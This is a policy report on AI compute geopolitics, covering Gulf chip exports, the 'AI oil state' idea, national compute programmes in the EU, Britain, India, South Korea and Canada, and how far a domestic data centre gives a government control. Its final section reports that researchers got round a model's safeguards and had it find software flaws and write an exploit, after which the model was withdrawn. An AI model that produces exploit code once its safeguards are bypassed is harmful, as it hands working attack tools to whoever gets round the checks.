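Most of the argument in the United States over the July rule was about one sentence, in which BIS said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Powers adds that representatives of Sheikh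 Tahnoun bought 49% of World Liberty for $500 million shortly before Trump's inauguration.

These payments make it harder to tell whether American officials are bargaining hard for the country, especially when the investment terms and security conditions are secret, but they don't prove that anyone bought the rule.

### Export promotion and Pax Silica

The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips in most of the world. The Trump administration wants other countries to adopt American AI before they adopt Chinese AI, and has built two programmes around that aim.

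Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Companies put together packages that can include chips, data centres, cloud services and models, and the government helps sell them through diplomacy and finance. The packages still need any export licences the law requires. The program appeals to the United States because a country that buys several layers of its AI system from American companies will find it harder to switch to Chinese ones.

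Chavez finds that the programme has a clear plan for promoting exports but not for supervising them. The order puts one group in charge of coordinating diplomacy and finance, but makes nobody responsible for monitoring how buyers use the technology. The government already had a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance, with audits and regular reports, but no Gulf operator appeared to have joined it by October 2025. BIS could require membership before it renews G42's exemption.

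Pax Silica is a State Department initiative that the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Its founding declaration compares compute to the oil and steel of the twentieth century. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written as war approached in the Gulf, lists Qatar and the UAE among its ten signatories. Signing gives the Gulf states a place alongside the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, although they produce neither. It does not entitle them to chips, because BIS still decides on export licences.

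### The argument for an "AI oil state"

In *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht uses the term "AI oil state" for a country that gains the kind of power oil exporters have by renting out compute. Writing in 2025, he was sceptical of most national plans to build data centres, but thought the UAE had a real chance of becoming an AI oil state and Saudi Arabia a smaller chance. He describes four sources of leverage.

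The simplest way for a country to benefit from compute is to rent it out. A country with cheap energy and a reputation for reliability can buy chips and lease them out at a profit. This gives it little power, because unhappy customers can look for another supplier.

A country with a large share of the compute market could gain more power by withholding capacity to push up prices, perhaps by announcing an energy shortage or necessary repairs. Leicht thinks it would have to be subtle, because open manipulation would drive away customers and the allies who supply its chips.

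The third source of leverage is a threat to switch sides. In a severe crisis between the United States and China, a Gulf state could seize the American chips on its territory and let China use them. Leicht considers this suicidal in normal times but potentially powerful in a crisis, when 2 million H100-equivalents, about as much as China's entire stock at the end of 2025, might make a difference.

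Finally, an AI oil state could sell compute to countries that realise too late that they are short of it. Leicht imagines Germany discovering a shortage in 2026 and being unable to build large data centres quickly. It might then turn to the Gulf, as it turned to Qatar for gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Gulf state could charge a high price and expect political favours as well.

Leicht estimates that a major oil power in the 2010s controlled around 5% of world production. He thinks that, in the best case, the UAE could plausibly reach about 2 million H100-equivalents through 2026 and up to 20 million in the 2030s, perhaps 5–10% of the world's compute.

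The UAE is far behind that forecast. Going by Epoch AI's cost estimates, the first two buildings at Stargate UAE, which are not yet in service, should hold about 100,000 chips, equivalent to some 230,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 44 million H100-equivalents in July, so the two buildings would add about 0.5%. Microsoft and others have some chips elsewhere in the UAE, but no published figure suggests that these bring the country close to the forecast.

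AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia for Humain's customers by August 2026, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Humain planned to start installing its next Nvidia chips in the last quarter of the year.

The forecast's estimate for the buildings was reasonable, but its estimate of their market share was optimistic. Stargate UAE will probably reach 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the world will have far more compute than it has now. Even if global compute only doubles from its July level, the completed cluster will have little more than 2% of it. If American companies control four-fifths of the cluster's chips, G42's own share of global compute will be under half a percent.

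Supply pressure won't work for now, because at its 2026 rate of production Nvidia could replace the first two buildings' computing power in about four days. A rescue is more plausible, because a single country needs much less compute than the whole market. But the campus is reserved for American cloud companies and approved providers, so Germany would probably have to rent from one of them, and an American company could claim much of the credit.

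### How far compute resembles oil

A Gulf state that cuts oil production this year can sell the same barrels later, possibly at a higher price. It can't do this with compute, because nobody can store an unused hour of chip time. If a chip and its share of the data centre cost $14,000 a year, leaving 100,000 chips idle would waste $1.4 billion a year.

Chips also have to be replaced, and the replacements need American approval. Oil exporters buy foreign equipment too, but a much better well elsewhere does not make an old one uncompetitive after five years, as better chips can. The Gulf states also rely on American companies for software updates, spare parts and the best models. A Gulf state could credibly threaten to seize the chips, since they would keep working for some time. But the operators might delete the models before they left, and no more chips would arrive, so the state could carry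 out the threat only once.

The analogy works better when applied to customers. Countries hold oil reserves for shortages, but Leicht points out that they can't stockpile AI output. If a bank's AI system stops, the bank has no stored output to use. Even a small supplier could therefore do serious damage to customers who depend on it.

Gulf states also have some power over their data-centre customers because moving is expensive. But most AWS customers left the damaged zones within six months of the March 2026 strikes, and customers that know they can move will not concede much to stay. The Gulf states would have more power if data centres elsewhere were full.

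Oil exporters gained power partly by acting together, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia compete for chips and tenants. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* argues that this competition weakens both against American suppliers. If one refuses Washington's terms, the other may get the chips.

Leicht's best argument, which doesn't depend on market share, is that an AI oil state's lasting advantage is its ability to get chips running when slow permits, weak grids or public opposition stop other countries from doing so. If opposition to data centres grows in the United States, American companies will need foreign sites more, and Gulf governments can ask for more in return. The war has weakened this advantage. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. Dispersing and hardening the campus will take more time and money, and the threat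 also leaves the UAE more dependent on American protection.

In *America holds the chips*, published in the Washington Examiner, an Emirati writer calls his country's bet on compute the most ambitious it has ever made and the one most likely to fail.

### Gulf money in American AI companies

The Gulf states may have more power as investors in AI companies than as hosts of data centers. MGX was one of OpenAI's main backers in a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, took over a large stake in Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also invested in Anthropic. Powers reports that MGX and the Qatari fund invested in xAI.

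Chavez warns that this could reverse the leverage. An American company that needs Gulf money may give Gulf customers priority for scarce chips, keep quiet about human rights, or lobby Washington for easier export rules. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government and state investors in November 2026, while funds in the region were discussing a share of a $20–30 billion financing round. This puts OpenAI in a particularly awkward position, because bargaining hard over the rent at Stargate UAE would mean confronting a government whose money it may also want.

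The largest pledges deserve some scepticism. Powers puts pledged Emirati investment in the United States at $1.4 trillion over ten years. Spread evenly, that would be $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output. But even a small part of it would matter to an AI company that loses money and has to keep raising capital.

### Diversion and authoritarian rule

American critics worry that chips sent to the Gulf will help China. A Chinese company could rent them through intermediaries, or someone could copy the models that run on them. Chavez also describes a slower danger he calls drift. An operator starts with 100,000 licensed chips, then adds a few thousand more, some power and another building. No single change looks important, so officials may never review the whole site. The July rule makes drift more likely at G42, because BIS no longer has to approve each purchase.

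In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, replied that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and dismissed some of the criticism as inaccurate. He has an obvious interest in the rule, but physical smuggling does look less likely in Abu Dhabi than in Southeast Asia. American companies will operate much of the campus and would notice if thousands of chips disappeared. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, but remote access is harder to police than smuggling.

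The other objection is that the chips strengthen unelected governments. They could help Gulf rulers monitor their citizens and gain more influence abroad. Partly for this reason, the Carnegie Endowment's paper on a compute coalition recommends that democracies host new data centres first.

Supporters reply that if the United States refuses, the Gulf states will buy from China, which would ask for fewer safeguards. Chavez takes this view, although he thinks the safeguards need to be much stronger. The Middle East Institute adds that the United States cannot build more compute than China without foreign sites. The argument about Chinese suppliers is weak while Huawei has so few chips to export, so the United States could have asked for more. The argument will become stronger if Chinese production catches up.

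American operators offer only partial protection against misuse. They can spot suspicious customers and cut them off, but they work under Emirati or Saudi law, and a host government could order them to cooperate. At sites that Humain runs itself, there may be no American operator to object. The published terms cover diversion and Chinese access but not domestic surveillance by the host governments. BIS could add a condition on surveillance when Humain next applies for a licence, or when G42 asks to keep its exemption in April.

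## National compute programmes in other countries

The Gulf states are building AI computing power mainly for foreign customers, while most other governments that pay for it want it for their own researchers, companies and public services. The EU, Britain, India, South Korea and Canada all have large programmes, and each divides the cost and risk with private companies differently.

### What a country might want compute for

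How much compute a government should buy depends on what it wants to run. Leicht describes four possible aims, each needing different chips, buildings and people.

| Aim | Chips | Security | Skills and other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run sensitive AI services at home | Enough for a short list of uses | High, against spying and sabotage | A forecast of which services need it |
| Run all AI services at home | A large stock, though older chips will often do | High for closed models, lower for open ones | Enough customers to fill it |
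| Train specialised models | Possibly a small number of the newest chips | High, because the data or the model is secret | Engineers and suitable national data |
| Train frontier models | As many as the country can get | High, because the weights are worth stealing | Some of the world's best researchers |

Sensitive services include record systems that hold confidential data, software that helps run a power grid, and factory systems too time-sensitive to run from another continent. A government can list these services and estimate how many chips they need.

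Running every AI service domestically costs far more. Domestic computing will often be more expensive than imports, so the government has to subsidise it or require customers to use it. Even then, the country must keep importing new chips and models. Leicht doubts that the added independence is worth the cost for many countries.

Training specialised models suits armed forces and industries with data they don't want to share. Training frontier models is much harder. The best Chinese models are only months behind the frontier, so Leicht's 2025 claim that everyone who had tried to catch up had failed, except perhaps Elon Musk's xAI, now looks too strong. But few countries have as many AI engineers as China.

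His main complaint is that most governments haven't decided what their compute is for. In 2025 many planned to have 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, with no forecast of demand and few provisions for security. He considers buying chips before choosing an aim a poor approach, though perhaps an unavoidable one. The same chips can train a model one month and run it the next, but adding strong security to a finished building is expensive, and more chips won't make up for a shortage of researchers.

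### Five programmes side by side

| Programme | Public money | Planned size | Who owns the chips | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, about €2 billion of it firm | At least 600,000 H100-equivalents | Private consortia | Nothing yet |
| UK AI Research Resource | £250 million, then more than £1 billion | 20 times its 2025 size by 2030 | Public institutions | Two supercomputers |
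| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion, including non-computing projects | 10,000 chips (2024 target) | Private cloud companies | 34,381 chips |
| South Korea's chip purchases | About $1 billion in 2025 | Up to 50,000 chips for the government | The state | About 13,000 chips ordered in 2025 |
| Canada's compute strategy | C$2 billion | No chip target | Public bodies and companies | First award in December 2024 |

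### The EU's gigafactories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating states, opened bidding on 30 July 2026 for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Private consortia will finance, build and run them. EuroHPC and the participating governments will promise in advance to buy some of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets these minimum sizes and EU contributions:

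| | Each of four medium sites | Each of three large sites | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100-equivalents at full scale | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Power for computing at full scale | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | Up to €4 billion |

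National governments must at least match the EU's €5 billion, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that most of this isn't guaranteed. The EU has committed only the first €1 billion, and the other €4 billion depends on a 2028–2034 budget it hasn't yet adopted.

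The EU also won't pay more than 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. A large site would therefore have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, so a consortium that spends close to that minimum will probably receive less than €1 billion.

The public money buys a modest share of the computing time. If an hour on an H100-equivalent costs €2, the €400 million of public money for a large site's opening phase would pay to run about 4,600 of its 40,000 H100-equivalents around the clock for five years. The €2 billion for all seven sites would pay for about 23,000, roughly the size of JUPITER, EuroHPC's existing publicly owned supercomputer in Germany.

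Much of the computing time will go to people who don't need direct access to chips. At the medium sites, half is for development platforms for scientists and programmers, and half is for finished AI services for public bodies and small companies. At the large sites, the split is 60 to 40. A government that wants to train a large model can ask for one undivided block of chips, but the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it. This is a weak guarantee for a programme meant to support training very large models.

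Subject to screening, the consortium can sell the remaining time to customers anywhere, possibly including the large American cloud companies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that this is contradictory, because the companies most able to fill a gigafactory are the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. To address this, the EU requires bidders to plan to win more European customers over time, but that will be hard to enforce if those customers don't come.

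### Eighteen months of delays

In early 2025 the European Commission promised €20 billion for four or five AI gigafactories (Euronews, *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*, 2025). By June it had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites (European Commission, *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025), though these don't commit anyone to pay.

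In December 2025 the European Commission expected to open the call for AI gigafactories in January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*, but it opened five or six months later than expected. EuroHPC then moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that EuroHPC had received no bids, which proves little because the original deadline was still three weeks away.

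The next extension is more worrying. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extends the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures or committed funding. The deadline for the large sites stayed at 3 December.

Serious bidders include a consortium of Nokia, the telecoms company Telia and three other firms, formed to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Portugal has offered up to €200 million to buy computing time at Sines, on its Atlantic coast (The Portugal Brief, 2026, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*). The €200 million equals the matching funding a large site needs for its opening phase.

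The Commission wanted the gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Each consortium will have up to 18 months after signing its contract to open its site. If the medium sites sign in June 2027, they could open as late as December 2028.

Europe's publicly owned machines are further along than the gigafactories. JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and EuroHPC expects another machine of its class, Alice Recoque, in 2027 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). Researchers can apply to use EuroHPC's computers free of charge. Companies can too if they promise to publish their results (Nagar and Eaves, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, 2025). This condition spreads the benefits but deters companies that want to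 keep their work secret.

### Seven gigafactories against one American cluster

Epoch AI put the computing equipment at xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in September 2026. All seven European gigafactories at full scale would need at least 930. In computing power they would be further behind, because Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents:

600,000 ÷ 1,200,000 = 50%

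When they open, the seven sites would have at least 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about 18% of Colossus 2's computing power. A consortium that filled its power allowance with the newest chips could exceed its minimum. But Colossus 2 is already running, while Europe's full-scale sites depend on money that the EU may not approve until 2028.

Europe compares even less favourably for frontier training, because xAI can use most of its cluster to train one model, whereas the European chips will be spread across at least seven sites and serve many customers. One large gigafactory would have about a twelfth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

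A gigafactory would still be big enough for most other purposes. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and even a medium site will open with the equivalent of 25,000. The gigafactories could therefore train good specialised models and run AI services for millions of people. The Commission undersells them by presenting them as a way to catch up with American frontier developers.

### Britain's research computers and growth zones

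Britain's AI Research Resource currently consists of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. The programme serves public researchers, universities and small and medium-sized companies, according to the OECD's entry on the *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). The government has promised to expand it at least 20-fold by 2030.

Isambard-AI provides most of the present capacity, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as powerful as an H100. Twenty times that is about 110,000 H100-equivalents, or slightly more than one large gigafactory. At $40,000 for a B200, the extra chips would cost about $1.8 billion before servers and buildings. The government has set aside about £1 billion, which is less than that, so the target probably relies on chips getting cheaper. In June 2026 the government also announced £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according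 to Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026).

Britain has published more than most governments about who uses its public AI compute. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises an evaluation that the government commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI compute will return £6 for every £1 spent. Both results are encouraging, but the two-fifths figure relies on users' own judgement, and some of those users would have found other computers without the programme.

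The two machines had enough capacity for everyone during the period that London Economics studied. That is changing because Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund, now also gives start-ups time on them. The evaluation found signs that the system's capacity was already limiting demand. The machines are also ageing. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

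A separate report by the consultancy Technopolis forecasts that Britain's demand for advanced computing will grow from between 33 and 40 billion H100-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. This forecast is not a sound basis for buying chips, because even 33 billion hours would keep almost 4 million H100s busy all year. At New Carlisle's ratio of power to computing capacity, those chips would need about 6 gigawatts, three times Britain's data centre capacity. The report also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of Britain's demand. That would be about 5 billion of the 33 billion hours, but Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. The 15% comes from a survey that probably over-represents people who already use national computers, so it can't be combined with the forecast.

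In the AI Growth Zones, private developers buy the chips and the government helps mainly with power. The zones could become far larger than the research computers, but British researchers have no special right to use what developers build there.

### India's rented chips

India's government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.25 billion, for computing, data, skills and start-ups. Cloud companies, not the government, own most of the chips. They compete to offer the lowest hourly price, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users, including researchers, students, start-ups and public bodies.

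The mission has exceeded its original target of 10,000 chips. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) counts 34,381 chips from 14 providers. The government reached this total quickly because it could use chips that companies already had or were about to buy. But the total includes both powerful and weak chips, and it doesn't show how many are in use.

India has also concentrated some of its chips on a few developers of Indian-language models. In 2025 it gave the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months. If Sarvam kept them all running, it used about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek used to train V3. Sarvam released a model with 105 billion weights in February 2026. This is one of the clearest examples in the five programmes of a government choosing specialised training and supplying enough chips for it.

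### South Korea's purchases

South Korea's government buys chips directly. In 2025 it spent 1.46 trillion won, about $1 billion, on roughly 10,000 B200s and 3,000 H200s. Three Korean cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, were to install and run them. Together the chips have the computing power of about 26,000 H100s, slightly more than JUPITER. They are for universities, start-ups and the companies competing to develop a Korean foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.

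That October Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea. Most were for the private companies Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, and up to 50,000 were for the government.

The government had more trouble with its National AI Computing Centre. In early 2025 it asked companies to join a venture in which public bodies would own 51% and could make the companies buy back the public shares. No one bid in either of the first two rounds. The government then cut the public stake to less than 30% and dropped the buyback, and a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, submitted the only bid. Companies had evidently objected to bearing the financial risk of a centre that the state would control.

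### Canada's three funds

Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024 allocated up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to help companies build data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time.

The first award, up to C$240 million, went to the Toronto AI developer Cohere for computing at a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The award got a project started quickly but committed a third of the fund for private data centres to one developer.

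The fund for smaller companies covers up to two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud services and up to half the cost of foreign ones. At those rates, its C$300 million would support C$450 million of computing if companies used only Canadian services, or C$600 million if they used only foreign ones. Canada is therefore willing to accept less computing per dollar of subsidy in order to build up its own suppliers.

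Canada's federal budget of November 2025 set aside C$925.6 million over five years for large-scale public AI infrastructure. About C$800 million of this came from money the government had already provided for, so only about C$125 million was new.

### Who pays for idle and outdated chips

Each idle chip costs about $14,000 a year, so a programme without enough users soon wastes a lot of money. How the programme is funded determines who pays for the waste.

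| Design | Main examples | Who pays for idle chips | Who pays when chips become outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Britain, South Korea, JUPITER | The government | The government |
| Subsidised rental | India, Canada's fund for smaller companies | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Guaranteed purchase | EU gigafactories | The government for the time it has bought, the consortium for the rest | Mostly the consortium |
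| Help with land, power or tax | Britain's growth zones, India's tax relief | The developer | The developer |

Public ownership lets the government decide who gets the chips and give researchers free computing time. It also leaves the government with an old machine after about five years. A free service can hide waste, because users have no reason to ask for less than they might need.

**Subsidised rental** costs the government nothing when nobody uses the chips. The cloud company bears the risk of idle chips, so it may offer older ones it has already paid for, or withdraw its best ones when commercial customers pay more. The subsidy also adds little supply unless companies trust that it will last.

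A guaranteed purchase helps a consortium borrow, as a take-or-pay contract would. In the EU's version, the consortium pays for construction and running costs, and public payments start only once the site works. But the price is agreed in advance for five years, so if the market price of computing halves in that time, the governments will keep paying the agreed price. EuroHPC is better protected in the expansion phase, when the price for a given amount of performance can't rise above the original.

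**Help with land, power or tax** leaves the choice of chips to the developer. Britain offers quicker grid connections, and India's budget of February 2026 proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres. The government risks less money on chips, but it may give up tax on sites that companies would have built anyway. Other electricity customers can also end up paying for power lines to a data centre that never opens.

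### Water and carbon

Syed and colleagues model a cluster of 1,024 H100s in several countries. They assume it runs all year in a fairly inefficient building, where cooling and other equipment add 80% to the electricity the computers use.

| Country | Water with evaporative cooling (million litres a year) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
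| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

The same computing in Sweden would emit only 412 tonnes. Scaling the Indian figures to all 34,381 IndiaAI chips gives about 770 million litres of water and 460,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This is a high estimate, since many of the chips are weaker than H100s and some will be idle.

IndiaAI's carbon emissions are a bigger problem than its water use. Syed and colleagues estimate that India's data centres used about 150 billion litres of water in 2024. IndiaAI would add around half a percent to that, though this can still matter in a dry district. Immersion cooling, which submerges the computers in a coolant, cuts water use by about 98% in the UAE model. An efficient building would reduce India's emissions by a third, but only cleaner electricity would bring them close to Sweden's.

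Renting compute from Sweden would therefore be much cleaner than building it in India. Syed and colleagues accept that a government may still have good reasons to keep some computing at home. But the difference is a reason to keep the list of such uses short and to send ordinary training jobs to places with clean power. The EU could do this within its own borders by favouring sites such as the proposed Nordic-Baltic one.

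### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

A government can pay for access to compute instead of building its own. Grants for cloud time let researchers choose the newest chips and switch when better ones are released. They work badly in a shortage, because AI companies can outbid a university. They also fail if the aim is to protect sensitive data from foreign suppliers.

Talent is cheap compared with chips. In June 2026 Britain gave £60 million to AI labs at Oxford and University College London. *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* (Saran, 2026) presents the funding as recognition that Britain can't match the technology giants' spending on computing. The same money would buy about 2,000 B200 chips, not including servers. For a country that wants new ideas about AI, funding the labs is probably the better use of the money, provided their researchers can also get computing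 time.

The argument for **applications** is that a hospital or a small manufacturer gains more from a useful AI service than from a large domestic cluster. Syed and colleagues recommend small language models for poorer countries because they need far less power and water than frontier models. Open Future argues that a gigafactory pushes European AI towards the kind of work that needs one.

Nagar and Eaves make the best case for public computers. Universities produce knowledge that everyone can use, but they can't charge everyone who uses it, so they will never be able to pay what AI companies pay for chips. In 2025 the main American programme for researchers, the National AI Research Resource pilot, offered the equivalent of only about 5,000 H100s nationwide. The case supports supplying researchers much more strongly than it supports building commercial data centres with public help.

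Britain also knows more than the EU about who will use its compute. It started with two machines, counted the projects that used them, and is expanding as they fill up. The EU is asking for seven much larger sites before it knows who will use most of the capacity. It could reduce the risk by making expansion funding depend on how heavily each site is used in its opening phase and how many of its customers are European.

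## How much control a domestic data centre gives a government

A government that builds its own data centre still needs foreign companies for its chips, much of its software and usually the AI models it runs. Any of these suppliers, or their governments, may be able to interrupt the service. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers worldwide, whether or not they owned a data centre.

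### Five ways to interfere

Suppose a European health ministry runs an AI assistant in a data centre in its own capital. An American cloud company operates the site, the chips come from Nvidia, and an American developer supplies the model.

| Layer | Who abroad could interfere | Means | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | A hostile state | Physical attack | Immediate |
| Operator | The cloud company or its home government | Warrants, sanctions, locked accounts | Minutes once the company acts |
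| Chips | Nvidia or the US government | Refusal to supply new ones | Years |
| Software | The vendor or its home government | Withheld updates, suspended licences | From the next licence check to many months |
| Model | The developer or its home government | Closing access | Hours |

A foreign court can't send officers to a domestic data centre. A hostile state would have to use force, as Iran did against Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

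The operator has to obey two governments. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States, China and several other countries have laws that make their companies hand over data wherever they store it. A warrant would leave the assistant running, but sanctions could force the company to stop serving the ministry. S&P Global considers encryption crucial because it makes data unreadable to outsiders. If the ministry holds the keys, encryption protects its stored records, but the operator can still shut the service down.

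A ban on new chips would work much more slowly. Installed chips would keep running, and the ministry would notice the ban only when it needed to add or replace some.

If a vendor stopped updating its software, the existing version would usually still work, but new security holes would stay open. According to CIO Dive, a Stanford HAI study found that Nvidia's "sovereign" AI products could lock customers in, because switching to AMD or Intel would be costly. The study also found that such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often leave buyers dependent in different ways.

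The ministry could lose access to the model fastest. The developer could tell the cloud company to cut the ministry off, even if the weights were stored in the same building. The ministry could prevent this only if it had its own copy of the weights and staff who could run them.

### Which countries host training chips

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the first systematic attempt to map the territorial layer. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese. They listed every cloud region (a group of linked data centres in one area) and recorded which of five Nvidia chips a customer could rent there.

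Of the 39 countries with a cloud region, 30 offered the V100, A100 or H100 chip. Only 17 (16 if Hong Kong is counted with mainland China) offered the A100 or H100, which the study treats as the chips suited to training. The other 13 offered only the older V100, which is better suited to inference. The H100, then the best chip available, was offered only in eight cloud regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

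Lehdonvirta and colleagues call these two groups the "Compute North" and the "Compute South", and call all other countries the "Compute Desert". A country in the North could, for example, require an audit before a developer trains a model on its territory. A country in the South could control which models companies run there, but would have less say over how developers make them.

US export controls explain the lack of H100s in China but not in Brazil. Experts the researchers interviewed thought cloud companies had put their best chips near the first big customers, in the United States. Developers elsewhere could send training jobs there with little loss of performance, so the companies had no strong reason to spread the chips out.

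The method's main weakness is that it records whether a region has a type of chip but not how many. A region with 100 A100s counts the same as one with 10,000. The interviewees thought American regions probably had more of each type, so counting chips would probably show a larger American lead.

It also leaves out Google's own AI chips, private clusters, smaller cloud companies and government supercomputers. These omissions can matter a lot for a single country. Finland is classed as part of the Compute Desert because its one cloud region offered none of the five chips, but the country hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips.

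The OECD has since automated the method and sorts chips into four tiers. It still can't see how many chips a country has, and its top tier includes both Nvidia's A100 from 2020 and the far more powerful B300. A country could therefore get the highest rating with a small number of old chips.

### Who runs the sites and who makes the chips

The same team repeated the census in 2025 with three European cloud companies added. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the results.

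| | 2023 census | 2025 census |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with training chips | 17 | 24 |

Some of the increase may come from the added companies. The more important change is that *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, also covers who owns the data centres and who supplies their chips.

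American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. The EU had 27 of these regions on its territory, so non-European companies ran at least 21 of them. Only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers, and American designers supplied over 95% of the total, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. A European government that looks fairly independent based on where its data centres are can therefore still depend almost wholly on foreign chip suppliers.

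Richardson and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They collected public reports up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects linked to AI, those operated by American companies made up 56% of the value. Every AI project whose chips were known used American chip designs.

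Companies from the host country operated only 11% of the data centres by value. The operator of another 36% is unknown, so the domestic share could be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Information about China was also limited.

One estimate puts 76% of world computing capacity within reach of American law, counting the 54% inside the United States and 48% of the rest. The same calculation with Epoch AI's figures for AI compute gives about 80%, even if American companies operate nothing in China. The US government could make a legal claim on this share, but it would still need the company to cooperate, and the host country might order the company to do the opposite.

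### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

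On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

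The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to IAPP, a White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later tested eight other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all eight could produce the same exploit.

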